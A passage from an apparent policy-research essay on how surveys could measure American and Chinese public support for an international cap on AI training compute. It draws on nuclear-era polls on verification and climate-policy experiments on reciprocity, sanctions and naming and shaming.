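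Every proposal should come from the same source and cover the same subject. If one agreement came from the United Nations and another from Beijing, people would draw conclusions about who had joined and whom the inspectors would favour. Opinions on a training cap may also differ from opinions on autonomous weapons. A second sample could answer the same questions about weapons.

A pilot survey would help researchers avoid choosing an inspector that respondents already dislike, as some disliked Greenpeace in the climate experiment. The pilot could use questions similar to those in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, which reports a survey asking 2,000 US adults which of six kinds of organisation they would trust most to manage powerful AI.

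After each pair, respondents should also say whether they support or oppose each agreement. At the end, they should say which country they think is more likely to face the penalties. If heavy sanctions are popular with people who expect China to be punished but unpopular with people who expect the United States to be punished, that would support the idea that Americans in the climate experiment were worried about their own bills.

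The experiment could also test the two motives behind the reciprocity condition without relying on a gift-card game. Half the respondents would see how much experts expect each agreement to reduce the risk of a disaster, with the amount picked at random. If China's participation raised support much less in this half than in the other, beliefs about effectiveness would account for much of the reciprocity effect. The rest could reflect fairness or fear of falling behind.

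A parallel survey in China would replace "US and its allies without China" with "China and its partners without the US". Chinese respondents might hesitate to criticise an agreement their government seemed to favour, so every proposal should state that neither government has taken a position.

With 32,000 proposals in total, the margin of error would be a little over 1 point for the average effect of a feature and about 3 points for an interaction between inspections and penalties. That is precise enough to find out whether penalties matter much more to people when independent inspectors can catch violators. Testing whether that interaction depends on China's participation would be much harder, because the margin of error would be about 8 points. Halving that margin would take 16,000 people, roughly a third as many as Gallego and colleagues surveyed.

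## Testing verification: inspections, cheating and trust in the rival

An AI limit "with inspections" could require each government to fill in an annual form about itself, or it could place foreign engineers in its data centres full time. People who say they support inspections may be picturing either. To test whether support depends on verification, researchers have to tell respondents who inspects, what the inspectors see, how likely they are to catch a cheat, and whether they will also inspect the respondent's own country.

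American pollsters have written such questions about nuclear weapons since 1945. Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989) collects the wording of dozens of them, and several would work for AI with small changes.

| Detail | How a nuclear poll put it | Possible wording for the AI cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Teams of one Russian, one Englishman and one American (1945) | Teams of American, Chinese and Swiss engineers |
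| What they see | "any property in any country at any time" (1945) | Data centres and chip records, but not users' conversations |
| Chance of detection | Whether the US could catch the Soviet Union cheating (1979) | "Experts expect inspectors to catch 8 in 10 violations" |
| Inspections at home | Whether inspectors may search American property (1946) | "Chinese engineers would also enter American data centres" |

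The easiest detail to forget is that inspectors would also search the respondent's own country and might learn its secrets. In March 1946, 75% of Americans wanted international inspectors to look for secret bomb-making. The pollsters then asked those people whether they would let the inspectors search American property even if this revealed how the United States made its bombs, or whether that would be "going too far". The AI equivalent would be letting Chinese engineers learn how American companies train their models. A poll that doesn't mention inspections of American companies may only measure support for inspecting China.

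The chance of detection is harder to put into words. The 1979 question asked what people believed, which helps explain their views, but an experiment also has to state a chance of detection and vary it. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times instead asked how certain people would need to be that the Soviet Union was complying: 100%, 75%, 50% or less. Certainty of compliance is different from the chance of detection, since someone who already trusted the other side could be 95% certain it was complying even if inspectors caught only half of all violations.

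### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

The most detailed public proposal for a US–China agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes limiting the number of calculations used to train a model.

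| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These rules are much stricter than a cap on future giant models. Nobody could retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Satellites cannot detect the calculations themselves, so inspectors would check the chips in three steps.

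1. Find the existing ones. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Track new ones from the factory. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes this easier.
3. Check what the chips are doing. Running a finished model for users would be allowed, while training a new one above the limit would not. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access, until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do the job on the chip.

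Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. One hidden cluster of that size would therefore pose little threat, although a government could try to combine many.

Better training methods are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The limit for unmonitored training is 100 times lower than the level at which training is banned. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored training run could produce a model that now requires a banned one. The proposal therefore also restricts research on better methods. Inspectors can't detect this research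 by counting chips, so they would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

Respondents might react very differently to chip counts than to government interviews with scientists. A survey can't detect any such difference if it mentions only "inspections", or if it describes only the chip counts and then reports support for the whole agreement.

The proposal gives no overall chance that cheating would be detected, and Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work, so a survey writer has no expert figure to quote. The best solution is to give different groups of respondents different chances of detection, perhaps 30%, 60% and 90%, and see how much support changes.

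### The nuclear freeze polls of 1982

In the early 1980s, a large protest movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In a New York Times/CBS poll from spring 1982, 72% of Americans supported a freeze on both arsenals at their existing levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength (The Christian Science Monitor, *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, 1982).

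That 42-point drop is not necessarily the effect of cheating, because a freeze could favour the Soviet Union even if both sides complied. The Reagan administration's supporters argued that the Soviet arsenal was already stronger, in which case a freeze would lock in its lead. The AI version of this worry is that a cap would let China catch up without breaking any rules. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead.

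The Times and CBS asked about cheating separately, in two follow-up questions that Graham reproduces. They didn't use split samples.

| Who got the question | Condition added to the freeze |
|---|---|
| The 79% who favoured a freeze or didn't know | Either side "could cheat on the number of its nuclear weapons without being detected" |
| The 28% who opposed a freeze or didn't know | Both sides "could catch the other country if it were cheating on the agreement" |

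The two groups add up to 107% because people who didn't know got both questions. So 7% didn't know, 72% favoured a freeze and 21% opposed it, which matches the newspaper's figure. The 30% is not an answer to either question and presumably comes from another follow-up. If the pollsters asked that one only of the same 79%, the 30% might be a share of those people, or about 24% of the public.

Asking only some people a follow-up question usually biases the result, but here the bias should be small. Hardly anyone would oppose a freeze and then support it because cheating was undetectable. Some supporters might oppose a freeze that had good detection, perhaps because it would mean Soviet inspectors in American factories, but the question didn't mention inspectors.

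The format has two other problems. Support could rise by at most 28 points if cheating were detectable but fall by as many as 72 if it weren't, so undetectable cheating would probably seem to matter more even if people cared equally about both. Many of the 72% already in support may also have assumed that each side could check on the other. If so, telling them this would hardly raise support, while telling them cheating was undetectable would lower it.

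That assumption would have been natural in 1982, because campaigners often presented the freeze as verifiable. In November, voters approved a freeze that could be "checked and verified by both sides" in California, a "mutual, verifiable halt" in New Jersey and a "Mutual Nuclear Weapons Freeze" in Michigan. The quotations are from *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the freeze.

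The paper's main objection to this wording was that a freeze might not be verifiable at all. Satellites couldn't show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or a dozen, and they could miss small-scale secret production. On-site inspectors would have helped, but the Soviet government had long refused to let them in. The Heritage Foundation's point about wording is fair, although it had an interest in making verification sound hopeless. Voters who support a "verifiable" freeze haven't said what they would do if experts thought inspectors would miss a third of violations.

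The same problem affects a 1983 Gallup poll for the National Association of Evangelicals. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 60% of evangelicals favoured a freeze agreement with the Soviet Union, and describes this as support for a "verified freeze". The result is striking because more of the group approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms (41%) than disapproved (26%). But we can't tell how much verification added to support, because there was no version of the question without it.

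### People mention verification mainly when pollsters do

A Gallup question from April 1954 measured the verification condition more directly. Gallup told people that the United States and Russia had both proposed outlawing nuclear weapons but couldn't agree on how to inspect each other, and offered three positions.

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Try harder to agree, even if it means giving up some demands for strict inspection | About 10% |
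| Keep trying, but reject any plan without strict inspection | 69% |
| Give up trying to agree | 13% |
| No opinion | 8% |

If the answers are taken literally, 69% of respondents were conditional supporters. However, the question described strict inspection as one of "our demands", so choosing the first option meant giving in to Moscow. The middle option also let people sound both peaceful and careful.

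Few people raise the condition themselves. In May 1958, the Minnesota Poll asked whether the United States should go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests after the Soviet Union proposed that all countries stop. 62% wanted to go ahead and 24% wanted to cancel. Just 3% said the United States should cancel if it could be sure Russia would keep its agreement.

A poll that doesn't mention verification is weak evidence of how many people would insist on it, because someone who hasn't thought about cheating can object strongly once an opponent of the treaty brings it up. The gap between 69% and 3% illustrates this, but it doesn't measure the effect of prompting, since the two polls covered different policies and populations.

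### Did Americans who distrusted Moscow oppose agreements?

Distrust of the Soviet Union did not stop most Americans from supporting a nuclear freeze in 1982. In March of that year, 66% told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep its part of a nuclear agreement, and only 17% said it could. In July the figures were 68% and 17%. A poll taken between these two surveys found 72% support for a freeze.

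If 72% favoured a freeze with the Soviet Union and 66% distrusted the Soviets, at least 38% (72 + 66 − 100) must have done both. This is approximate because the samples were different, but it suggests that more than half of the freeze's supporters distrusted the Soviets.

In a 1955 survey, 40% of respondents thought that the United States should sign a promise not to use nuclear weapons, even though they doubted that Russia would keep its agreements. When interviewers asked why, some said that it was worth trying or would show a desire for peace. Others said that if Russia broke the promise, the United States could too.

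That last answer makes sense for a promise not to use nuclear weapons, because everyone would know if a country had used one. But a government might not find out for years that its rival had secretly trained a powerful AI model. Distrustful people may therefore insist on inspections only when violations wouldn't be obvious.

The 1963 test ban fits this explanation. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which other countries could detect from outside, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect. Among Americans who had heard of the treaty, 63% wanted the Senate to approve it and 17% didn't. Distrust of the Russians was the main reason for opposition, given by six in ten opponents, or only about 10% of everyone who had heard of the treaty. Some supporters also said they didn't trust the Russians.

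In other cases, distrust probably did put people off agreements. In March 1981, 38% of Americans said one of the most convincing reasons to rely on military strength was that agreements with the Russians were a waste of time, because the Russians never kept them. But people could choose two or three arguments, and the list included none for negotiating, so the 38% may include some who would have supported a well-inspected treaty.

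Some polls combined distrust of the Soviets and opposition to arms treaties in a single question, so their results can't separate the two. Three polls between 1984 and 1988 asked whether people agreed that the United States should sign no agreements limiting nuclear arms "because the Soviets will not keep their end of the bargain". Someone who expected the Soviets to cheat but wanted a treaty with inspectors would have had to disagree, giving the same answer as someone who trusted the Soviets completely.

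### How far inspections can reassure a distrustful person

A simple calculation shows why distrust could either raise or lower demand for inspections. Let t be the chance that a person gives China of keeping the cap, and p the chance that inspectors detect a violation. Suppose they never accuse a country that is complying. If they report no violation, the person should now put the chance of compliance at

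t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − p))

With inspectors who catch 80% of violations, people with different levels of trust end up here:

| Trust before the inspection | Trust after a clean report | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 16 points |
| 20% | 56% | 36 points |
| 50% | 83% | 33 points |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |

Distrust should increase the value people place on inspections only up to a point. People who trust China hardly need inspections, and those who are almost certain that it will cheat will conclude that inspectors who found nothing missed something. People between these extremes gain the most from inspections.

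In the assurance game described earlier, keeping the cap was the better choice for the United States only if China was more than two-thirds likely to comply. A clean report from inspectors who catch 80% of violations would persuade the person who started at 50% that compliance was likely enough, but not the person who started at 20%, who would need inspectors to catch more than 87.5%. A person who started at 5% would need them to catch over 97%, so for very distrustful people the quality of inspections matters much more than whether inspections happen at all.

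The calculation leaves out deterrence. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may decide not to cheat, so inspections can raise trust before anyone has visited a data centre. People also don't update their beliefs this neatly, and some will see the need for inspections as proof that China can't be trusted.

### Trust in China on AI

Americans seem to trust China about as little on AI as they trusted the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a possible international agreement to limit AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. The project's summary gives no field dates, sample size or outside sponsor, but the poll refers to a White House document from October 2022, so it dates from then or later. The wording may also have lowered trust, because "the Chinese Communist Party" sounds more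 hostile to many Americans than "China" or "the Chinese government". A split sample could show how much difference the wording makes.

Half of the respondents still preferred limits on American AI development after considering the threat from China, down from 66% before. At least 24% of respondents must therefore have preferred limits even though they distrusted the party.

The party breakdown also gives little sign that distrust leads to opposition.

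| | Don't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply | Prefer limits when first asked |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 82% | 66% |
| Swing voters | 75% | 65% |
| Democrats | 66% | 64% |

Republicans were 16 points more distrustful of China than Democrats but no less supportive of limits. However, the limits in this question applied to American AI development, so they didn't depend on China keeping its word. Someone who wants to slow American companies because of job losses can want that whether or not China cheats. The poll doesn't show whether the same person would support an agreement that China might break, and it didn't mention inspections.

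Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on trust in the governments, organisations and companies involved in governing AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

The American and Chinese publics would probably each trust their own country's inspectors most and welcome the other's least, but an agreement that sends American inspectors to Chinese data centres would have to send Chinese inspectors to American ones. Neutral inspectors might avoid the strongest objections in both countries, although neither public would trust them as much as its own. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China each to be able to verify compliance independently. This would give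 both governments the strongest assurance, but it could be harder to win public support for than neutral inspection.

Li also found that people who support international cooperation and see AI as good for society trust more of these actors, including the rival. Trust may make people more willing to cooperate, willingness to cooperate may make them more trusting, or some people may be both trusting and cooperative by nature. The finding doesn't rule out that distrustful people would support an agreement if it included good inspections.

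A poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First suggests that other publics share some of this distrust. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most respondents saw China as ahead of the United States in AI, but that China did worse on trust. However, trusting a country in general differs from expecting it to keep a treaty. People may distrust a Chinese chatbot with their data and still think that Beijing would honour an agreement that served its interests.

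### Who should oversee powerful AI?

The spring 2025 American survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* comes closer to linking worries about China with a demand for monitoring. When asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have a responsible entity oversee them, 78% of respondents gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

Those numbers aren't evidence of support for the verification condition, because the question was about monitoring AI systems, not countries. Its suggested overseers were the US government or a nonprofit. Someone who answered 10 might still oppose letting foreign inspectors into American data centres.

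The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who picked another option, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

The table shows how the odds of choosing each overseer, instead of "none of the above", change with each one-point rise in an attitude rating, among people who are alike in the other characteristics included in the statistical model.

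| One point more on | Multinational partnership | US government | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | +12% | −9% |
| Concern about China leading in AI | −4% (not significant) | +14% | +11% |

People worried about China were more likely to choose an American overseer, but not clearly less likely to choose a multinational one. If that worry made people reject international oversight, we would expect a larger negative number in the multinational column. But the survey didn't say whether the multinational partnership would include China, and someone who fears China may like the idea of running AI with Britain and Japan.

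The researchers write that even among people who see AI as a national competition, those who cared more about monitoring were more supportive of multinational oversight. Their model doesn't show that, because it estimates one average effect of caring about monitoring for the whole sample. The effect could be strong among people who aren't worried about China and absent among those who are. The researchers could check this with their existing data by letting the effect of caring about monitoring vary with worry about China.

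### An experiment on distrust and inspections

No published AI experiment, including the conjoint experiments described earlier, appears to have randomised verification on its own. The claim that distrust makes Americans want inspections for an AI agreement is therefore plausible but untested.

A fairly simple survey could test this. Researchers would first ask people how likely China would be to keep a cap on AI training if nobody checked. A few weeks later, the same people would read about a cap that both countries had accepted. A random half would be told that no outsider could check compliance, and the rest that inspectors in both countries would catch 9 in 10 violations. The delay matters because people who have just said that China will cheat may feel they have to oppose the cap.

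The results might look like this invented example:

| | No inspections | Inspections | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust China | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| Don't distrust China | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

With inspections, a majority of distrustful people support the limits, and inspections add five times as much support among them as among everyone else. Distrustful people are still less supportive in both columns, so a poll without the inspections version would suggest that distrust simply leads to opposition.

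With 4,000 people, 74% of them distrustful, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about 7 points, small enough to detect the 20-point difference in the example. A study would need a larger sample and a trust question with more than two answers to test whether the most distrustful people are harder to reassure than the moderately distrustful, as the calculation above predicts.

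Researchers should also tell a random half of the inspections group that Chinese engineers would enter American data centres, and tell the other half only that independent experts would check both countries. If support among distrustful people were much lower in the half that read about Chinese engineers, that would suggest the distrust that makes them want inspections in China also makes them reject Chinese inspections in America.

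The experiment is worth repeating for autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace, so people may be more willing to accept foreign inspectors for military uses. But the chip checks would help little, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can run on a small computer and look exactly like one that waits for a human order. If the survey described 90% detection for such weapons, respondents would be judging an agreement that nobody knows how to verify.

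## Testing the response to violations: withdrawing or punishing

People's views on penalties in a treaty may not predict what they will want once a country has broken it. An American might oppose automatic sanctions for fear of higher prices at home, yet demand sanctions once inspectors catch China cheating. Another might insist on penalties in the treaty, hoping nobody will use them, but then oppose sanctions that would make phones more expensive. The conjoint experiments described earlier tested penalties as a feature of a treaty. Most evidence on how people react when other countries fall short comes from climate policy.

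Suppose China breaks the cap on AI training that it shares with the United States. The United States has four possible responses:

| | US keeps its own cap | US drops its own cap |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions or criticism | Lets the violation pass | Direct reciprocity |
| Sanctions or criticism | Punishment through other issues | Withdraws and punishes |

Under direct reciprocity, a country restrains itself if and only if others do. It can instead keep its own restraint and punish a violator by harming its trade or reputation. If the public insists on direct reciprocity, one violation could end the cap, whereas a public that prefers sanctions lets its government respond without abandoning the agreement.

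### Most people rejected direct reciprocity on climate

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, looked for support for both strategies in polls from the United States and 25 other countries. In 2009 the German Marshall Fund asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their own side should make every possible effort on climate change, however little others did, or only match what others did. On average, 79% favored making every possible effort. Support for only matching others was highest in Turkey, at 39%.

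A World Bank poll in 16 countries asked people whether their country should commit to limiting emissions if other countries reached a global agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to take steps even without one. Because the same people answered both questions, their combined answers show how many would support action only with an agreement and how many only without one, which a split sample can't show.

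| | 16-country average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Act either way | 86% | 73% |
| Act only if others agree to | 8% | 12% |
| Act only if others don't | 3% | 3% |
| Don't act either way | 4% | 13% |

The word "responsibility" may have pushed people towards answering yes, as Tingley and Tomz acknowledge, although the more neutral Marshall Fund question also found large majorities for acting regardless. The two World Bank questions also describe different actions, a problem Tingley and Tomz don't discuss. "Taking steps" could mean much less than accepting a limit in an international agreement. Someone who wants their country to sign a strict treaty with others, but only to subsidise a few solar panels if it acts alone, counts as willing to act either way.

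Naming China made little difference. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80% of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions whatever others did. Just 9% wanted cuts only if both industrial countries and developing countries such as China and India made them too.

Tingley and Tomz also checked whether people said yes because they thought action would be free. In every country in the World Bank poll, people who expected energy prices to rise were at least as willing to act regardless of others as people who didn't. This suggests that support didn't depend on thinking action would be free, but people who accept that prices must rise may already be unusually committed to climate policy.

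The researchers asked 708 Americans how the United States should respond if most other countries changed their fossil fuel use by various amounts. They scored the answers from −100 (the US should use a lot more) to 100 (a lot less). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. The average didn't fall if other countries burned more.

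Of the respondents, 55% gave the same answer in every scenario, 23% consistently wanted the United States to do more when others did more, and 5% consistently wanted the opposite. Since everyone answered all five questions, some may have repeated an answer to look consistent. The sample came from an online marketplace for small jobs and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

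### Sanctions were much more popular than retaliation in kind

The same 708 people then read about a country that had promised five years earlier to use less fossil fuel, had instead greatly increased its use and was refusing to change course. A random half read that the country had only said it would cut back, while the rest read that it had signed a treaty promising to do so under international law. Respondents ticked every action they thought the United States should take.

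| US response | Verbal pledge broken | Treaty broken |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Increase US use of fossil fuels | 3% | 2% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% |

Of the climate studies, this experiment most closely resembles a violated AI treaty. The treaty raised support for ending trade by 14 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 21. If the same is true of AI, a signed treaty would give governments more public backing for sanctions than a spoken understanding like the one Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

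The 3% and 2% for burning more fuel probably understate support for direct reciprocity. The scenario didn't say that the United States had cut its own emissions, so respondents could only retaliate by polluting more than they already did. By contrast, a country that dropped an AI cap would be lifting a restriction it had accepted as part of a bargain. More people might have chosen a closer climate equivalent, such as "cancel planned US cuts".

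Support for ending trade may be overstated. Respondents knew that the country traded heavily with the United States, but the scenario didn't say what ending that trade would cost. The treaty group had 375 people, so the margin of error on the 51% is about 5 points, which is too wide to show a majority even before allowing for the unusual sample. About a fifth of respondents also wrote in private diplomacy, which wasn't on the list. Some argued that hostile measures were out of proportion or would hurt the United States.

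Sanctions may also be less acceptable abroad. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that, in a survey of climate policy experts, those in rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were most likely to see trade measures as legitimate and useful. Experts elsewhere worried more that such measures would damage cooperation.

### Does news of other countries' failures weaken support?

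Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, tested the effect of bad news directly. In late 2016 they surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Randomly assigned groups first read true information about recent coal use, either in their own country alone or also in the other superpower, the United Kingdom or "other countries". A control group read nothing. Everyone then made five choices, each between two climate agreements.

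People in both countries preferred agreements that included more of the large emitters, and Americans particularly wanted China to take part. People in both countries also preferred agreements with stronger legal status and enforcement. This suggests that Americans in the 2012 climate experiment disliked heavy penalties partly because they were told households would pay them.

News about other countries changed these preferences very little. In China it had no detectable effect. Among Americans, news that China was burning more coal increased support for including China and for a formal legal agreement. But support for a legal agreement also rose among Americans who read only about their own country's coal use, so that reaction wasn't specific to China's behaviour. In one comparison, reading that British coal use had risen made people 12 points less likely to choose the agreement that had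 been most popular in the control group, but they still chose it more than 75% of the time.

The researchers conclude that other countries' failures don't reduce public support for climate action. Their design is poorly suited to showing this, because respondents had to pick one of two agreements. Even if news about Chinese coal had halved the number of people who wanted any agreement at all, one agreement in each pair would still have been chosen. Some indirect evidence does support the conclusion. People who were losing interest in climate policy would presumably become more sensitive to its cost, but Americans who read that other countries were burning more coal were, if anything, less sensitive.

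A rise in coal use is also a much weaker provocation than a broken treaty. Respondents did not read that a country had violated an agreement or have to decide whether to stay in one. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer mention another limitation, that burning less coal makes the air cleaner at home. People may therefore want to cut back whatever other countries do.

### Support rose when other economies joined in

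Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, disputed the claim that other countries' policies hardly matter. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of their country introducing a carbon tax. Approval was 53% in the version where only their own country decided on the tax and 59% in the version where "other major economies" did too.

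The experiment also varied what respondents read about the tax's effects:

| What experts think the tax will do | Own country | With other major economies |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 53% | 59% |
| Avoid most of the damage from climate change | 57% | 62% |
| Avoid a few of the damaging consequences | 55% | 54% |

If people wanted other countries to join only because this would make the tax work better, telling them how well it would work should remove the effect. This information did remove the effect when experts expected the tax to achieve little, but not when they expected it to achieve a lot. Bechtel and colleagues admit that the two results support different conclusions. Perhaps people care whether others share the burden only if the policy is worth having. In a follow-up question, people who had read about other economies were also more likely to say that the tax would spread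 the costs of climate change fairly.

The 6-point effect is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points if each version went to about 1,000 people. In a 2021 draft by Bechtel and colleagues, the country results range from a rise of 10 or 11 points in France and the United Kingdom to no rise in Germany. With only about 330 people per version in each country, chance could explain a lot of that variation.

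The second experiment, the conjoint mentioned earlier, included another 4,000 Americans. The draft reports that very high costs at home reduced the chance of choosing a policy by 25 points when other countries paid very little, but by 21 points when they paid just as much. People particularly liked policies in which both sides paid the same amount. If the amounts differed, it hardly mattered who paid more.

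Yet higher costs abroad also made a policy less popular in general, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of higher costs at home. So people didn't simply want foreigners to sacrifice as much as possible. The researchers suggest that they may have worried about pressure to follow suit, or about the welfare of people in other countries.

### How much do the three studies really disagree?

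| | Tingley and Tomz | Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer | Bechtel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should our country act, and how should it treat a violator? | Which agreement is better? | Should our country adopt a carbon tax? |
| News about others | Good and bad | Mostly bad | Good |
| Cost to households | Mostly unstated | Stated | Stated only in the conjoint |
| Surveys | 2002–2013 | 2016 | 2018–2019 |

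Much of the dispute comes from describing similar numbers differently. In the World Bank poll, 8% would act only if other countries agreed to act, and 3% only if they didn't, so an agreement among other countries would raise support by about 5 points, close to the 6 points in the carbon tax experiment. Among the poll's American respondents, the difference is 9 points. The same study can therefore show that more than four in five people don't care what others do and that other countries' participation raises support.

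Between 6% and 47% of people in the carbon tax experiment could be conditional supporters, by the method used earlier for the US–China cap.

The stage at which people hear about other countries explains most of the remaining difference. Bechtel and colleagues told some respondents that other countries were joining in, before their own country had acted, and support rose. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer mainly told people that other countries were doing worse, and support changed little. Tingley and Tomz tested both directions on the same people and found the same pattern: support rose in the first case and changed little in the second. So evidence that China's participation would help win approval for a climate agreement doesn't show that the public would want to leave if China later cheated.

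The timing of the studies explains less of the difference in their results. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggest that people may increasingly see cutting emissions as the right thing to do even if others fail to do so. If that were the main reason for their result, the effect of other countries' participation should have been even weaker in 2019, yet Bechtel and colleagues found an effect that year.

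People may care more about equal sacrifice when an agreement costs them a lot. In their reanalysis of the 2012 climate experiment, Tingley and Tomz found that people valued broad participation about equally whatever the agreement cost them, but the number of members doesn't show how much each one pays. In the later conjoint, which did state what others paid, equal sacrifice made the most difference when costs at home were high.

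Support may also depend on how firmly other countries commit. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. They found that a government's pledge raised foreign publics' support for ambitious climate policy only if the pledge did not depend on other countries acting. A Chinese offer to cap AI training "if the United States does" might therefore win over fewer Americans than a cap China had already adopted.

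Governments may be more influenced by other governments' actions than their citizens are. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) found that countries set more ambitious updated climate targets when their closest political partners had already submitted strong ones. This is a correlation, and partners may have had other reasons to move together, but it gives some reason to doubt that a government will follow the unconditional views its voters express in polls.

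### Can foreign criticism turn voters against their own government?

Public criticism was the most popular punishment in the 2013 study, but it deters cheating only if it harms the violator. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz tested whether criticism reduces a government's support at home. In the main experiment, 2,884 Americans read that a future US government had joined the Paris climate agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5%, or cut them by the full 25%. Half the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

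| What the US did | Approval, no criticism | Approval, with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, a government that did a fifth of what it had pledged was almost as popular as one that did everything. If other countries criticised only broken promises, full compliance would be about 30 points more popular than partial compliance, instead of 9.

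Some of the 22-point drop may have come from reminding people that the United States was doing very little and violating its promises. The criticism of the 5% cut included this point, while people who saw no criticism had to work it out themselves. An American newspaper making the same point might have had a similar effect. To isolate the effect of foreign criticism, researchers would need to test the same accusation from a domestic source.

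In further experiments, an apology with a promise to do better reduced the 22-point drop to 8 points, while telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries. It lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

This suggests that foreign criticism could discourage an American government from quietly bending the rules of an AI cap, for instance by exempting a few military models. The experiments covered only Americans, so they provide little evidence about whether criticism would restrain Beijing. Chinese citizens might never hear the accusation, or might side with their own government. Criticism also has no effect on voters while a violation remains secret.

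### Do people reward fighters who obey the laws of war?

A study of armed conflict offers some evidence on whether people care about violations when security is at stake. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of France, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2019. Respondents read about a civil war between a foreign government and an armed opposition group. The survey randomly described each side as either "following" or "violating" international laws that limit how combatants may fight.

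On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.35 to 0.40 for violators and 0.55 to 0.60 for those who obeyed the law. This gap didn't depend on what the other side was doing, so people apparently didn't excuse a side's violations when its enemy was committing them too. This fits the low support for direct reciprocity on climate.

The evidence that people want to punish violators is weaker. Respondents rated economic responses from 1, strong support for sanctions, to 7, strong support for aid, with 4 meaning no economic action. The foreign government's average rating was 4.2 in the United Kingdom and 4.5 in the United States when it violated the law, and 5.0 in both countries when it obeyed. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards aid even for violators. Every respondent read that each side was either obeying or violating the law, so the experiment can't separate rewarding obedience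 from punishing violations.

A smaller American survey in 2024 varied how much the war affected US security and economic interests. Obeying the law raised approval of the foreign government from 0.43 to 0.53 when the US stakes were low, and from 0.35 to 0.55 when they were high, so higher stakes didn't make people indifferent to the rules. But these respondents were judging somebody else's war, while an American deciding whether to keep a cap that China has broken has to consider the danger of the US being the only one to obey it.

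Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that public opinion pushes democracies to obey the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. This is closer to direct reciprocity than most of the climate results.

### Why cheating on AI is different

| | Cheating on emissions | Cheating on an AI training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to countries that comply | Slightly more warming, shared by everyone | Possibly a lasting military or economic disadvantage |
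| What their own restraint still achieves | Less warming and cleaner air | Less risk from models built at home |
| Can they make up for the violation? | Yes, by cutting more | Not by training fewer models |
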